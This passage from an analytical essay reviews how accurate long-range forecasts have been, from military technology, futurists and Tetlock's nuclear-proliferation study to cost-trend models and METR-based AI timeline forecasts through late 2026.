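Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much better result. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare technology in about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a research report, a magazine article and a novel by an American intelligence officer. Ten senior civilian US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. A technology counted if anyone, in any country, had built and tested a complete system, offered one for sale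 or put one into use. The judges could give partial credit, such as 0.5 for a forecast that was half true. The average score was 0.76.

Kott and Perconti made several choices that probably raised this figure. They left out forecasts that were too vague to judge. They also looked only at technologies that somebody had predicted, so failing to foresee an important weapon didn't lower a forecaster's score. They call this a profound limitation, because an army that fails to anticipate a weapon may face it in battle. Where a forecaster had written that something was possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti changed it to a plain statement that it would exist, which made the forecasters look less cautious without lowering their score.

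Kott and Perconti describe an earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which found that only 14% of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead were successful, compared with 38% or 39% for shorter periods. Much of the gap between this 14% and Kott and Perconti's 76% may come from the scoring. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the error in its date was within 30% of the forecast's length, so a 20-year forecast had to be right to within six years either way. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as a success if it appeared at any time up to 2020. People can be much better at predicting what engineers will eventually build than when they will build it, and Fye and colleagues' rule is stricter about timing.

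Accuracy also varied with the kind of technology. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for forecasts about sensing, communication, computing and electronic warfare, but 0.65 for forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright had found a similar pattern in *The Year 2000*, where about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, but fewer than half of the rest were. He suggested that the cost of computing and communication was already falling steadily in 1967, so the forecasters had a trend to follow.

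A third study of long-range forecasts covered only 18, all about mental health care. In 1981 a group of experts predicted that nine developments would occur within 30 years and that nine others would not, and they were right about 13 of the 18. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time. This is some evidence of skill, but only if the answers were not obvious in 1981.

### Science fiction writers and professional futurists

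The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how well past thinkers predicted the future, without selecting those who became famous by getting big things right. To answer this challenge, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He chose them because they were known for entertaining fiction rather than accurate predictions.

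He hired the consultancy Arb Research, whose staff spent about eight weeks searching roughly a third of the three writers' non-fiction. They marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no existing trend pointed that way). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead. "Difficult" predictions are those rated 4 or 5, and both percentages leave out ambiguous cases.

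| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct | Share correct, difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on their phone screens. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got only one of 17 difficult predictions right, and some of his successes were easy predictions, such as that nobody would travel through time.

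Karnofsky thought Asimov's forecasting record was impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad, and he called the three together mediocre but not hopeless. He argued that people who now forecast the arrival of transformative AI should do better, because they have spent thousands of hours on evidence and counterarguments, while the three writers mostly guessed off the cuff. In his view, even a 50% success rate on hard questions would be enough to take the AI forecasts seriously.

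Contrary to Karnofsky and Arb, the programmer Dan Luu found the record of futurists "overall quite bad", according to a forum summary by Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*. Luu scored those on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists who had made enough specific predictions. Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Kaku expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020, and Dixon expected paper-thin display sheets to be in significant use by 2005.

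Part of the disagreement comes from which forecasters were assessed. Luu's futurists mostly predicted sweeping changes, often by assuming that exponential growth would continue or speed up. Karnofsky noticed that many of Clarke's correct predictions amounted to saying that progress would not be very exciting. A person who predicts ten revolutions will usually score worse than one who predicts five revolutions and five cases of little change, even if both understand technology equally well.

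They also counted differently. Luu left out Kaku's statements that something "may" happen, because they are true whatever happens. Arb treated many undated predictions as if they had a date, and put doubtful cases in a separate column. If we count the doubtful cases as misses, Asimov's score falls from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. These scores are still far above Luu's figures, so generous treatment of ambiguity can't explain most of the gap.

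Arb's grading was sometimes harsh. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". A reader of Karnofsky's post pointed out that Arb had marked this as incorrect, although people first flew in space 12 years later.

Karnofsky and Luu asked different questions. Karnofsky asked whether thoughtful people could make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, and he deliberately ignored how confident they had been. Luu asked which methods of prediction deserve trust. Someone who predicts ten revolutions and is right about one may be useful to an investor who can afford nine failures, but a government should not plan as if all ten were coming. Karnofsky's modest conclusion seems justified, but it doesn't show that people who extend exponential curves are reliable.

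Luu's advice on what works has weaker support. He argues that good predictors know their subject deeply and study their own mistakes. One example he gives is the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right. But Yegge was mostly predicting five to ten years ahead, and Luu chose him from memory for his good record, which Luu acknowledges could introduce bias.

### Predictions of human-level AI

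Forecasters did better with computers and communication than with other technologies, but the record up to 2012 suggests that they do not do well with AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, searched the online literature and found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed the predictions in a 2012 paper.

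The predicted dates varied widely. Summarising the findings in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) reported a standard deviation of 26 years, even after leaving out predictions beyond 2100. They saw no sign that the predictions were converging and no evidence that experts differed from non-experts. The standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 years for non-experts. This similarity does not prove that the two groups were equally accurate, and nobody could yet measure the accuracy of predictions for dates still to come.

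Armstrong and colleagues found that more than a third of the predictions placed the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. The pattern held among experts, non-experts and the predictions that had already failed. This range is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to interest an audience but far enough away that nobody will soon prove them wrong. Armstrong and colleagues also tested a different explanation, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found no evidence for it.

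The failed predictions are a reason to distrust the method that produced them, but they don't show that later predictions of the same kind will fail. Someone who said "in 20 years" in 1970 was wrong, but someone who said it in 2012 could still be right in 2032. Even then, the correct date alone wouldn't show that the later forecaster had used a better method.

Armstrong and colleagues explain why expertise might not help in forecasting human-level AI. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face similar tasks repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Neither condition holds for these forecasts. Building AI systems is also a different skill from estimating how long the remaining work will take.

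In 1955, four leading researchers proposed a two-month workshop at Dartmouth College, where they thought ten carefully chosen people could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstract concepts. The proposal was thoughtful and detailed, and one of the four, Claude Shannon, had founded information theory. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no special knowledge of AI, correctly predicted that the field's optimism would fade. Armstrong and colleagues remark that, by all reasonable measures, the Dartmouth researchers should have been more reliable than Dreyfus.

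In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet completed the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal. Language models have since learned to do much of what it described. The Dartmouth researchers were right that machines could do these things, but they underestimated by more than half a century how long the work would take. Their case fits the general impression given in a forum post, *Futurism's Track Record*, that past futurists judged what would be feasible far better than they judged dates or social effects. That impression is not based on a count of forecasts.

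### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock once said there was no evidence that political or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious" (quoted by Muehlhauser). Tetlock's best-known study of expert judgment, published in 2005, mainly covered forecasts of up to five years. But he had also asked some experts for much longer forecasts, and by 2022 he could score them.

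*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts made by 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each forecaster gave the probability of certain events within 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years, they estimated how likely each of 21 potential nuclear powers, mostly countries, was to declare that it had nuclear weapons and test one. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether a border would change or a region would break away.

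The researchers chose events that happen slowly and rarely, but not too rarely, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Expertise might help in predicting such events, whereas nobody could be expected to name the American president 25 years in advance, and anyone could see that Iceland was unlikely to build a nuclear weapon. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation because they had worked or written on it. Nine counted as specialists in borders and secession. On each topic, the other forecasters were highly educated generalists.

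The table gives the average Brier scores. The "no change" column shows what someone would have scored by giving every event a 0% chance. The "base rate" column shows the score for giving every event a probability equal to how often such events occurred. No forecaster could have known that frequency in advance, so it is a demanding comparison.

| Topic and horizon | No change | Base rate | Specialists | Non-specialists |
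|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All these scores are much better than 0.25 mostly because the events were rare, so the base rate is a more useful comparison. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was about half that of the base rate, and the non-specialists' was about four-fifths of it. On average, the specialists gave a probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-specialists.

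Tetlock and colleagues found that nuclear specialists raised fewer false alarms than non-specialists. They were testing whether the specialists had done well by warning about everything, since a dangerous world makes their work more important. When specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, the event failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. One forecaster said in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

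Border specialists had no such advantage. For border changes that occurred within 25 years, such as those between Russia and Ukraine, they gave an average probability of 37%, compared with 41% from non-specialists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear forecasters had better science to rely on. The engineering of a bomb is well understood, and a forecaster can ask whether a country has a weapons programme and feels threatened. Political scientists know much less about what causes borders to change.

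Accuracy fell with time on both topics, but the Brier score for borders got worse about 2.5 times as fast as the score for nuclear weapons. Over ten years the border forecasters' error was about a third lower than that of the base rate, but over 25 years it was only about 12% lower. By then, nearly all of what they knew about particular borders had stopped being useful, while the nuclear specialists' knowledge of particular countries was still of some use.

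Some of the long-range error may come from faulty arithmetic. If an event has the same probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, then the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 10% risk every five years therefore compounds to about 41% over 25 years. The forecasters' estimates were closer to this formula than to simple addition. But most who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little for the longer periods, perhaps because they anchored on their first number. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. The mean of many forecasters' estimates also beat most individual estimates, and the gain from averaging was largest at 25 years.

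The study is small, as the researchers acknowledge. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could choose only multiples of 10%. The researchers told them to round very small risks down to zero, and 65% of answers were zero. Every nuclear change in the data came from India, Pakistan or North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues report that specialists still did better in an analysis of only these hard cases, but a different 25-year period might have contained different surprises.

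In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The proliferation specialists said 5% on average and the others said 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. A single surprise could have reversed that result. If a nuclear war had broken out in that decade, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73 on their 10- and 25-year forecasts together, where lower is better, and people would now cite the expert forecasts as a case of complacency. Even if the true risk had been 5% every year, the world would have had about a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear war. We therefore can't tell from one run of history which group understood the danger better, and the same will be true of forecasts that AI will cause a catastrophe.

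Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the results at the three horizons and extended them. On these curves, after a little more than 50 years, border forecasts become no better than saying 50% every time, while nuclear forecasts stay better than that for a century. This extension deserves little weight because it rests on three points per topic, and because saying 50% is a poor strategy for rare events, so beating it proves little.

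Their main result is more solid. Specialists made useful forecasts 25 years ahead at least once, on a topic with known causes and a list of plausible candidates. This refutes the claim that nobody can forecast human affairs that far ahead. It is much weaker evidence about AGI, because forecasters in 1988 had already seen several countries build nuclear weapons and knew what a weapons programme looked like. Nobody has yet seen companies build AGI and learned which signs come first.

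### Survivorship and lenient grading

Suppose 1,000 people each make five predictions, each with a 50% chance of coming true. About 31 of them will get all five right by luck. If journalists interview only those 31, the public will hear only from people who seem good at prediction, an effect called *survivorship bias*. It can also distort one person's record, since somebody who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right can publicize only the 20 successes. Dreyfus may have benefited from it too, because people have more reason to remember a critic of AI whose warnings came true.

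Survivorship bias can also make forecasting look worse than it is, because people repeat spectacular failures more often than forecasts that were roughly right about something like population growth. Karnofsky reduced this bias by choosing writers who were famous for something other than forecasting, and Luu by starting from a list that somebody else had made. Tetlock and colleagues avoided most of it by choosing their questions before anyone knew the answers and keeping every forecaster's numbers.

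Lenient grading can change a record just as much. A widely repeated claim puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Luu arrived at 7% by checking a list of predictions that an article had cited to support that claim. Other graders' results fell in between. Karnofsky cites one project that scored the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009 and found roughly as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. A second project scored Kurzweil's predictions about 2019 and found almost three times as many false as true. Armstrong and colleagues, who also used volunteer judges, thought his predictions were surprisingly good but his self-assessment was very inaccurate.

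The graders used different sets of predictions, so some of this spread reflects real differences in accuracy. But much of it depends on whether graders count "close enough" as correct, and a grader who knows what happened can easily find a reading of a vague prediction that fits. Kott and Perconti got 76% by averaging their judges' scores, 81% by counting every forecast that was at least half true, and 89% by counting every forecast that pointed to a promising direction for research. The last figure is a poor measure of predictive accuracy, because a technology can remain promising for decades without working.

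People who now score AI forecasts for 2025 and 2026, or grade detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027*, have to make the same choices. They can reduce the resulting bias by fixing the criteria in advance, scoring every prediction rather than the memorable ones, and using judges who do not know who made the predictions. They also need to record what an ordinary informed person expected at the time. Without that baseline, readers cannot tell whether a forecaster with a 45% success rate did better than such a person would have.

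## Extending measured trends, and how fast the error grows

The forecasters of 1967 did best on computing, where costs were already falling steadily. One way to forecast technology is therefore to measure how fast something has been changing and assume the rate will stay about the same. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large the errors of such forecasts should be at each horizon, then tested the answer on the historical costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and Japanese beer. Both the forecasts and the outcomes in this kind of test are numbers, so nobody has to interpret what an old forecaster meant.

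### A random walk with drift

If a cost falls by the same percentage every year, its logarithm falls along a straight line. Farmer and Lafond write y for the natural logarithm of the cost and assume that

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ, the *drift*, is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology getting cheaper. The random shock nₜ averages zero and has a standard deviation of K. Shocks persist in this model, so if a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive than expected this year, the forecast for every later year starts from the higher price. Earlier researchers had usually fitted a straight line to the whole record, which amounts to assuming that the price will soon return to the line.

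A forecaster doesn't know μ and has to estimate it from the last m yearly changes. The estimate, μ̂, is their average. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τμ̂ to today's y, and the error is

τ(μ − μ̂) + (the sum of the next τ shocks)

The first part comes from misjudging the trend, and the second from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. Suppose that the shocks are independent. The sum of τ of them then has a variance of τK². The average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m, and because the forecaster repeats the same mistake about the trend every year, the mistake grows in proportion to τ and its variance in proportion to τ². Past and future shocks have nothing to do with each other, so the two variances add up:

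error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The table applies this to a forecaster with ten past yearly changes (m = 10). The typical error, in units of K, is the square root of the total.

| Horizon τ | Accumulated shocks (τ) | Misjudged trend (τ²/m) | Total | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 years | 10 | 10 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 30 years | 30 | 90 | 120 | 11.0 |

The typical error grows about tenfold between one year and thirty. At one year, nearly all of it comes from the next shock. The error from misjudging the trend equals the error from shocks when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back, and exceeds it beyond that. A longer record reduces only the error from misjudging the trend. With 100 past changes, the total squared error at thirty years would be 39 instead of 120, and 30 of that would still come from shocks.

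For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimate that K is about 0.15 and that the price has fallen by about 10% a year. A forecast based on ten past yearly changes would typically be off by a factor of about two in either direction after ten years, and about five after thirty. The trend implies that the price in thirty years will be one-twentieth of today's, so the typical range runs from about a quarter of today's price to a hundredth of it. That range is too wide for planning a factory, but the chance that panels won't be any cheaper is only about 3%, so researchers can still usefully study whether the price will fall over thirty years.

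The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same short record. With m past changes, this multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). The factor is 2 with five past changes and about 1.3 with ten. With three or fewer, the expected squared error is not finite.

### The test on past costs

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with a *hindcast*, which applies a forecasting method to past data as if what came next were unknown. At each point in each technology's history, they estimated the drift from only the five latest yearly changes and forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as implied.

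They put the excess down to shocks that are not independent, since a year of unusually slow progress tends to come before another slow year. To allow for this, they let a fraction θ of each year's new shock carry over into the next year. The variance becomes K²A*/(1 + θ²), where

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

If θ is zero, this is the original formula. With θ = 0.63, the value that best matched the errors, the totals for m = 10 become about 1.1, 35 and 217. The typical error at thirty years is then 14 times the error at one year, and the chance that solar panels won't get any cheaper in thirty years rises from 3% to about 9%.

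The correction is partly ad hoc, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to make the formula fit, while a weighted average of the values for individual technologies gave only 0.25. But that single value made the formula fit at nearly all of the 20 horizons, which was not guaranteed.

Their choice of technologies is also somewhat suspect. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known to leave out nuclear power. They report that the basic results hardly depend on which technologies they include, but they also found signs that real progress was a little slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

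Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. The cost of producing milk in the United States fell by about 2% a year, with a K of 0.02, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year on average, with a K of 0.83. A typical shock could more than double the cost of sequencing or more than halve it. Nobody knows why faster improvement comes with larger shocks. If the pattern extends to AI, whose trends are among the fastest on record, forecast errors would probably be much larger than those for solar panels.

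### Wright's law

Costs may fall because manufacturers gain experience rather than because time passes. In 1936 Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of making aeroplanes fell by a constant fraction each time cumulative production doubled, a relationship now called *Wright's law*. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year when production doubles every three years, but by less than 4% a year when it doubles every six.

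In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared the two approaches on 51 products and technologies and found them about equally accurate. They perform similarly because cumulative production has mostly grown at a steady exponential rate. If the log of cumulative production grows by a constant r each year, and ω is the effect of experience on cost, then cost has a constant drift of μ = ωr and the two approaches give the same forecast. We could tell from the data which one forecasts better only if production had grown very unevenly.

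The comparison slightly favors Wright's law, because Lafond and colleagues assumed that the forecaster already knew future production. But because the law predicts cost from production, a government can use it to estimate how cheap a technology would become if subsidies doubled its production, which it cannot do with a trend in time alone. The estimate is right only if experience causes the fall in cost, and part of the causation may run the other way, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

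### Growth in effective compute

The AI trends that most resemble Farmer and Lafond's data are trends in inputs. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, estimate the growth of *effective compute*, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. They multiply three yearly factors:

- Hardware improvements give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, a rate that has held for six decades.
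- Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade.
- Better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by about a factor of 3 each year.

The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. If that rate lasted a decade, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold.

Small errors in the factors compound into large ones over ten years. If each true factor were 20% higher than estimated, the combined yearly rate would be too low by a factor of 1.2³, or 1.73, and the ten-year total by a factor of about 240. If the three errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical error would be a factor of about 1.37 a year, or about 24 over ten years. The uncertainty about algorithms is much larger than 20%, since one estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite is a factor of 6 a year instead of 3. Using that estimate doubles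 the yearly rate and multiplies the ten-year total by 1,024. All of these are errors in estimating the trend, which is the source of error that grows fastest in Farmer and Lafond's formula.

The growth in spending is also hard to sustain. If spending grew 2.5 times a year for a decade, it would rise about 9,500-fold. A company that now spends $10 billion a year would then be spending $95 trillion, nearly the yearly output of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider what happens if spending stops growing. Better hardware and algorithms would still cut the computing cost of a given AI workload by at least a factor of 4 a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

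This claim is about the cost of doing what AI can already do. To predict what AI will be able to do, a forecaster also needs to know how much effective compute each new ability requires. Some researchers have tried to estimate this by comparison with the human brain. Genewein and colleagues think this step is much harder. If each equal step in ability needs ten times more compute than the last, exponential growth in compute produces only progress at a constant rate. If abilities grow in proportion to compute, they grow exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues don't think anyone can settle which will happen.

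### How long a task AI can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has tried to measure ability directly by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and having AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

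In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for the company's earlier o3, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. By the start of 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours to allow for a recent speed-up. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Cotra decided the forecast was much too low.

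But the 95% interval around those 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In November 2026 METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially and gives a doubling time of four months for the original trend. Models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

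The horizon must double 7.4 times to grow from 12 hours to 2,000, about a year of human work. Counting from early 2026, it would get there in the middle of 2028 if it doubles every four months, or in the middle of 2030 if it doubles every seven months, which is closer to the long-run rate. The uncertainty about the starting point matters less but is still considerable, because going from 5.3 to 66 hours takes 3.6 doublings, or more than a year at the faster rate.

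Testing more models would make each of METR's measurements more reliable, but in a random walk the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values, so extra measurements in between don't improve it. A forecaster who trusts only the faster trend since 2024 has about two years of data, however many models METR tests in that time. With m = 2, Farmer and Lafond's variance formula gives a total of 60 for a forecast ten years ahead, three times the figure for a ten-year record, even if K is known exactly.

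### What a time horizon measures

The doubling time has held up well when others have reanalysed METR's data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope, so a factor of 2.3 would move the forecast date by about five months at the faster rate. The slope itself could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. METR may have done this, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

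A steady doubling time also doesn't mean that AI is improving by equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On a better scale of difficulty, the early part of the trend might look less impressive and the later part more impressive.

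The answer also depends on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter than METR's on work picked at random from inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, so switching from METR's tasks to the easily checked ones would change the forecast date by well over a year. The required success rate matters too. GPT-5's horizon was more than two hours for 50% success but 25 minutes for 80%.

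The finding that the horizon has doubled every four months on this set of tasks is fairly solid. The claim that AI can do a day's work is an interpretation, which may overstate what AI can do in a job full of judgment and understate what it can do in one with clear tests of success.

### Turning trends into dates

The AI Futures Project, a group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, makes the best-known forecasts from METR's trend. Its first milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters estimate the current time horizon and how fast it grows, and judge what horizon an Automated Coder would need. They convert that horizon into effective compute and simulate how effective compute will grow as AI helps more with AI research. Each forecaster supplies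 a range of values for the uncertain quantities, and running the model many times gives a range of dates.

By August 2026 they had lost some faith in the time horizon, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would do. They also disagreed about how far its growth would speed up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other trends, AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version of their uplift method, uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is now u, the doubling time is D, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, then the wait is

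D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were u = 2, D = 5 months and U = 20, which give 4.2 doublings and a date in spring 2028. Based on a METR study, Kokotajlo also treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value of today's uplift, and that value moves the date to spring 2030. The estimate of D relies partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees judged their own speed-up, which people can easily exaggerate.

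The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found encouraging. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and, as they admitted, may have unconsciously leaned towards what they already believed.

### How the dates moved

The dates moved later, then earlier. The table gives medians unless noted. The *superhuman coder* is similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat more demanding. The *superhuman AI researcher* is more demanding still, roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

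| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Later than 2027 | 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

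*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario the group published in April, is set in the year they thought most likely for AGI, although their medians were somewhat later. During 2025 progress fell behind the scenario. One commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the accompanying forecast put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes in August. Newspapers covered the later dates as a retreat. Under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the Irish Examiner quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

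AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the reasons for moving the dates earlier again in April. METR had revised its measurements, and new models including Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. For a milestone ten doublings away, the cut from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date 15 months closer. Kokotajlo also found Opus 4.6 impressive, and lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. That change was based on his judgment of what the milestone requires, not on a new measurement, and it brought the date about another six months closer.

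The change in November had a different cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and, more tentatively, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times faster. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

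Lifland and colleagues made new forecasts in several ways. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gave a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of their own speed-up gave the middle of 2028. Keeping only the runs of the full model in which AI was making progress happen 1.7 times faster by November 2026 gave February 2027. These dates are more than a year apart, although they all rest on much the same evidence. The earliest is the most fragile because it depends on a small and unusual fraction of the model's runs. The model had made the speed-up very unlikely, so the model itself may be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues could not work out why it had not predicted the speed-up.

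Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little less than 50%.

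Mowshowitz also remarked that small differences in acceleration can greatly change when things happen. If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, the drift is no longer constant, and Farmer and Lafond's formula understates the error. Suppose that ability x grows at a rate of kx², so progress speeds up as ability rises. Starting from x₀, ability would become infinite after time 1/(kx₀), and a forecaster whose estimate of k was twice the true value would predict half the true time. Nothing real grows without limit, and Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and other frictions to slow such growth well before then. But nobody knows when those frictions will begin, and past data on steady growth give little indication.

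The AI Futures Project's dates are best read as conditional claims. Since August the forecasters have stated them on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that slowed it down would not prove them wrong. The claims are useful because anyone can change an input and see how far the date moves. They deserve much less confidence as predictions of a particular year, because Lifland's median for automated coding moved by a year and a half between January and April 2026.

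### From machines to society

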